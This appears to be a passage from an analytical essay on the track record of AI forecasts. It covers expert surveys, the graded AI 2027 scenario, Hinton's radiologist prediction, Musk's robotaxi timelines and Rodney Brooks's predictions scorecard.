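Other forecasters did somewhat better. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially in solving one, by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance of AI doing it by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but among many public predictions a few are bound to be right, so a single success is weak evidence that his next prediction will be.

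The 2054 date for solving the famous problem also conflicts with the same survey's date for HLMI. HLMI covers mathematicians' work too, yet respondents expected it in 2042, 12 years earlier. Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the expected date for HLMI moved about five years closer, while the date for the famous problem moved a few years further away. Respondents apparently didn't check these dates against each other, which is a reason to distrust both.

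### The grading of *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes month by month how AI might automate its own development and leave people far behind by the end of 2027. Many readers thought its timeline was far too fast. The group has since graded it, and Todd reports that actual progress has run at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of the period. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

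Progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace implies only a short delay so far. The scenario has AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. That would take about 26 months at 90% of the pace and about 33 months at 70%, moving the date to between mid-2027 and the beginning of 2028.

The group graded its own work, though Todd's separate comparison reached a similar conclusion. A more serious limit is that the scenario's first 18 months mostly continued existing trends. A good grade so far is a reason to take the forecasters seriously, but it doesn't test the scenario's controversial claim that progress becomes explosive once AI does most of the research, which happens in 2027 in the scenario. *AI 2027* also described the course of events that the group thought most likely. The group's median dates, which it thought were as likely to be too early as too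 late, were later.

### Radiologists and robotaxis

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists, and many can't find enough of them. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only image analysis.

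Software did become good at reading many kinds of scan. But radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, carry out procedures, discuss results with other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton predicted progress on one task fairly well but drew the wrong conclusion about the occupation. The same mistake is easy to make about any job when a machine learns to do its most visible task.

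Elon Musk has been wrong about dates more often. In 2015 he expected fully autonomous cars in about two years, and in 2019 he said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a taxi service in Austin only in 2025, with about 30 cars and an employee in the front seat of each. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) recounts that in October Musk promised 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, and by November was promising to double the fleet to about 60. He had also wanted to expand to six more cities by the end of 2025 but reached none of them. Driverless taxis did arrive in American cities, but later than he said and mainly from Waymo.

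In March 2024 Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the next year. At the end of 2025 the best models knew more than any individual, but GPT-5 had scored zero on storing new memories, and no system could do most jobs unaided. His prediction was wrong if "smarter" means matching human cognition, but if it means knowing more facts, it was already true when he made it.

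### Brooks' scorecard

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. In January 2026, he judged that the predictions had held up pretty well but that he had been "a little too optimistic", although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

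In July he added *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), in which he ruled early on several predictions for 2027 and 2028 because he saw no chance of a sudden change. Several of his forecasts concern abilities that parity in all work would require:

| Prediction | No earlier than | Brooks' assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A lab robot that finds its way around almost any American home, steps and clutter included | 2026 | No demonstration |
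| A lab robot that carries a package from a van to inside the front door | 2025 | No plausible demonstration |
| A robot in use that helps old people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | No robot does even one of these reliably |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest American cities | 2028 | Waymo served five cities in 2025 and aimed for ten in 2026 |
| A talking assistant that keeps long-term context and doesn't repeat itself | 2023 in the lab | Half met: fluent conversation, but no lasting memory |

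He also predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and that someone had already published the key paper. Large language models fit this prediction well, though he says he had no idea in 2018 that they would fulfill it.

The form of Brooks's predictions helps his score. "No earlier than 2028" is correct whether the robot arrives in 2029 or never, so a forecaster can accumulate successes by being cautious. Brooks doesn't hide this, and says that some of these robots are much further off than his dates. He also has an interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and he is a sharp critic of humanoids. But his failed predictions are informative, because he meant to be pessimistic and still expected more progress in robotics than occurred.

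Brooks thinks that people go wrong by confusing the speeds at which new ideas appear, hype grows, companies deploy a technology and the economy changes. Hinton's and Musk's forecasts both fit this explanation. So do Todd's results, in which forecasters badly underestimated benchmark scores but correctly expected little change in employment.

### From short forecasts to parity

By February 2023, Levermore had only eight milestones that researchers had given at least a 50% chance of being reached by then, too few to distinguish skill from luck. His method also rounded probabilities down, so a milestone given a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten counted as 10% after five and a half years. He scored only the researchers who were asked how many years it would take for a milestone to reach a given probability. Their median answer was ten years for a 50% chance of AI writing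 a top-40 hit, while researchers asked for the probability within ten years said 27.5%. The survey can therefore look well or badly calibrated depending on which group is scored.

Wording makes forecasts as hard to judge as numbers do. One survey milestone requires software to handle telephone banking "without annoying customers more than humans", which nobody can settle without a study. Respondents also predicted what leading labs could do, but outsiders can usually see only what those labs have done. A term in Brooks's forecast has since changed meaning. In 2018, a driverless taxi meant one that needed no human help, but Waymo's cars can get help from remote staff. He decided to count them for his prediction about 50 cities, which makes it easier to prove him wrong, but a less scrupulous forecaster could choose whichever meaning suited him.

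Most of the recent forecasting successes and failures also concern benchmarks. Matching human cognition depends at least as much on work that software can't grade, and hardly anyone has made forecasts about such work that are precise enough to score.

Adjusting the long forecasts by the errors in the short ones gives very different dates depending on which error is used. In December 2024 researchers expected HLMI in 18 years. In August 2025 Todd expected FrontierMath to take about five years to reach 97%, and it reached 94% in 13 months, less than a quarter of the time. Shortening the HLMI forecast by the same proportion would move its arrival to around 2029. Laundry was expected to take 5.6 years, but after nearly ten, robots still couldn't match a shop employee. A delay of that proportion would push HLMI to 2056 or later. Laundry may be the better guide because HLMI requires machines to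 do every task, including the slowest to be automated, unless AI systems that are good at research find a way to speed up robotics.

Armstrong and Sotala argue that people are fairly good at predicting "grind", the steady progress that comes from more money and effort, but bad at predicting insight, because nobody knows how long a missing idea will take to find. Improvement in benchmark scores over a year or two is mostly grind. If parity requires only more of the same, people who have forecast those scores well deserve some trust about parity too. If it requires a new idea, for instance about how a system could keep learning on the job, their record is almost no help in predicting when someone will have it.

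The other difference is feedback. Todd says his forecasts improved after he saw the results for 2025 and corrected his two mistakes. Forecasters can keep improving this way at predicting next year's models, but none has been able to learn from how far off a forecast of parity was, because machines have not reached it.
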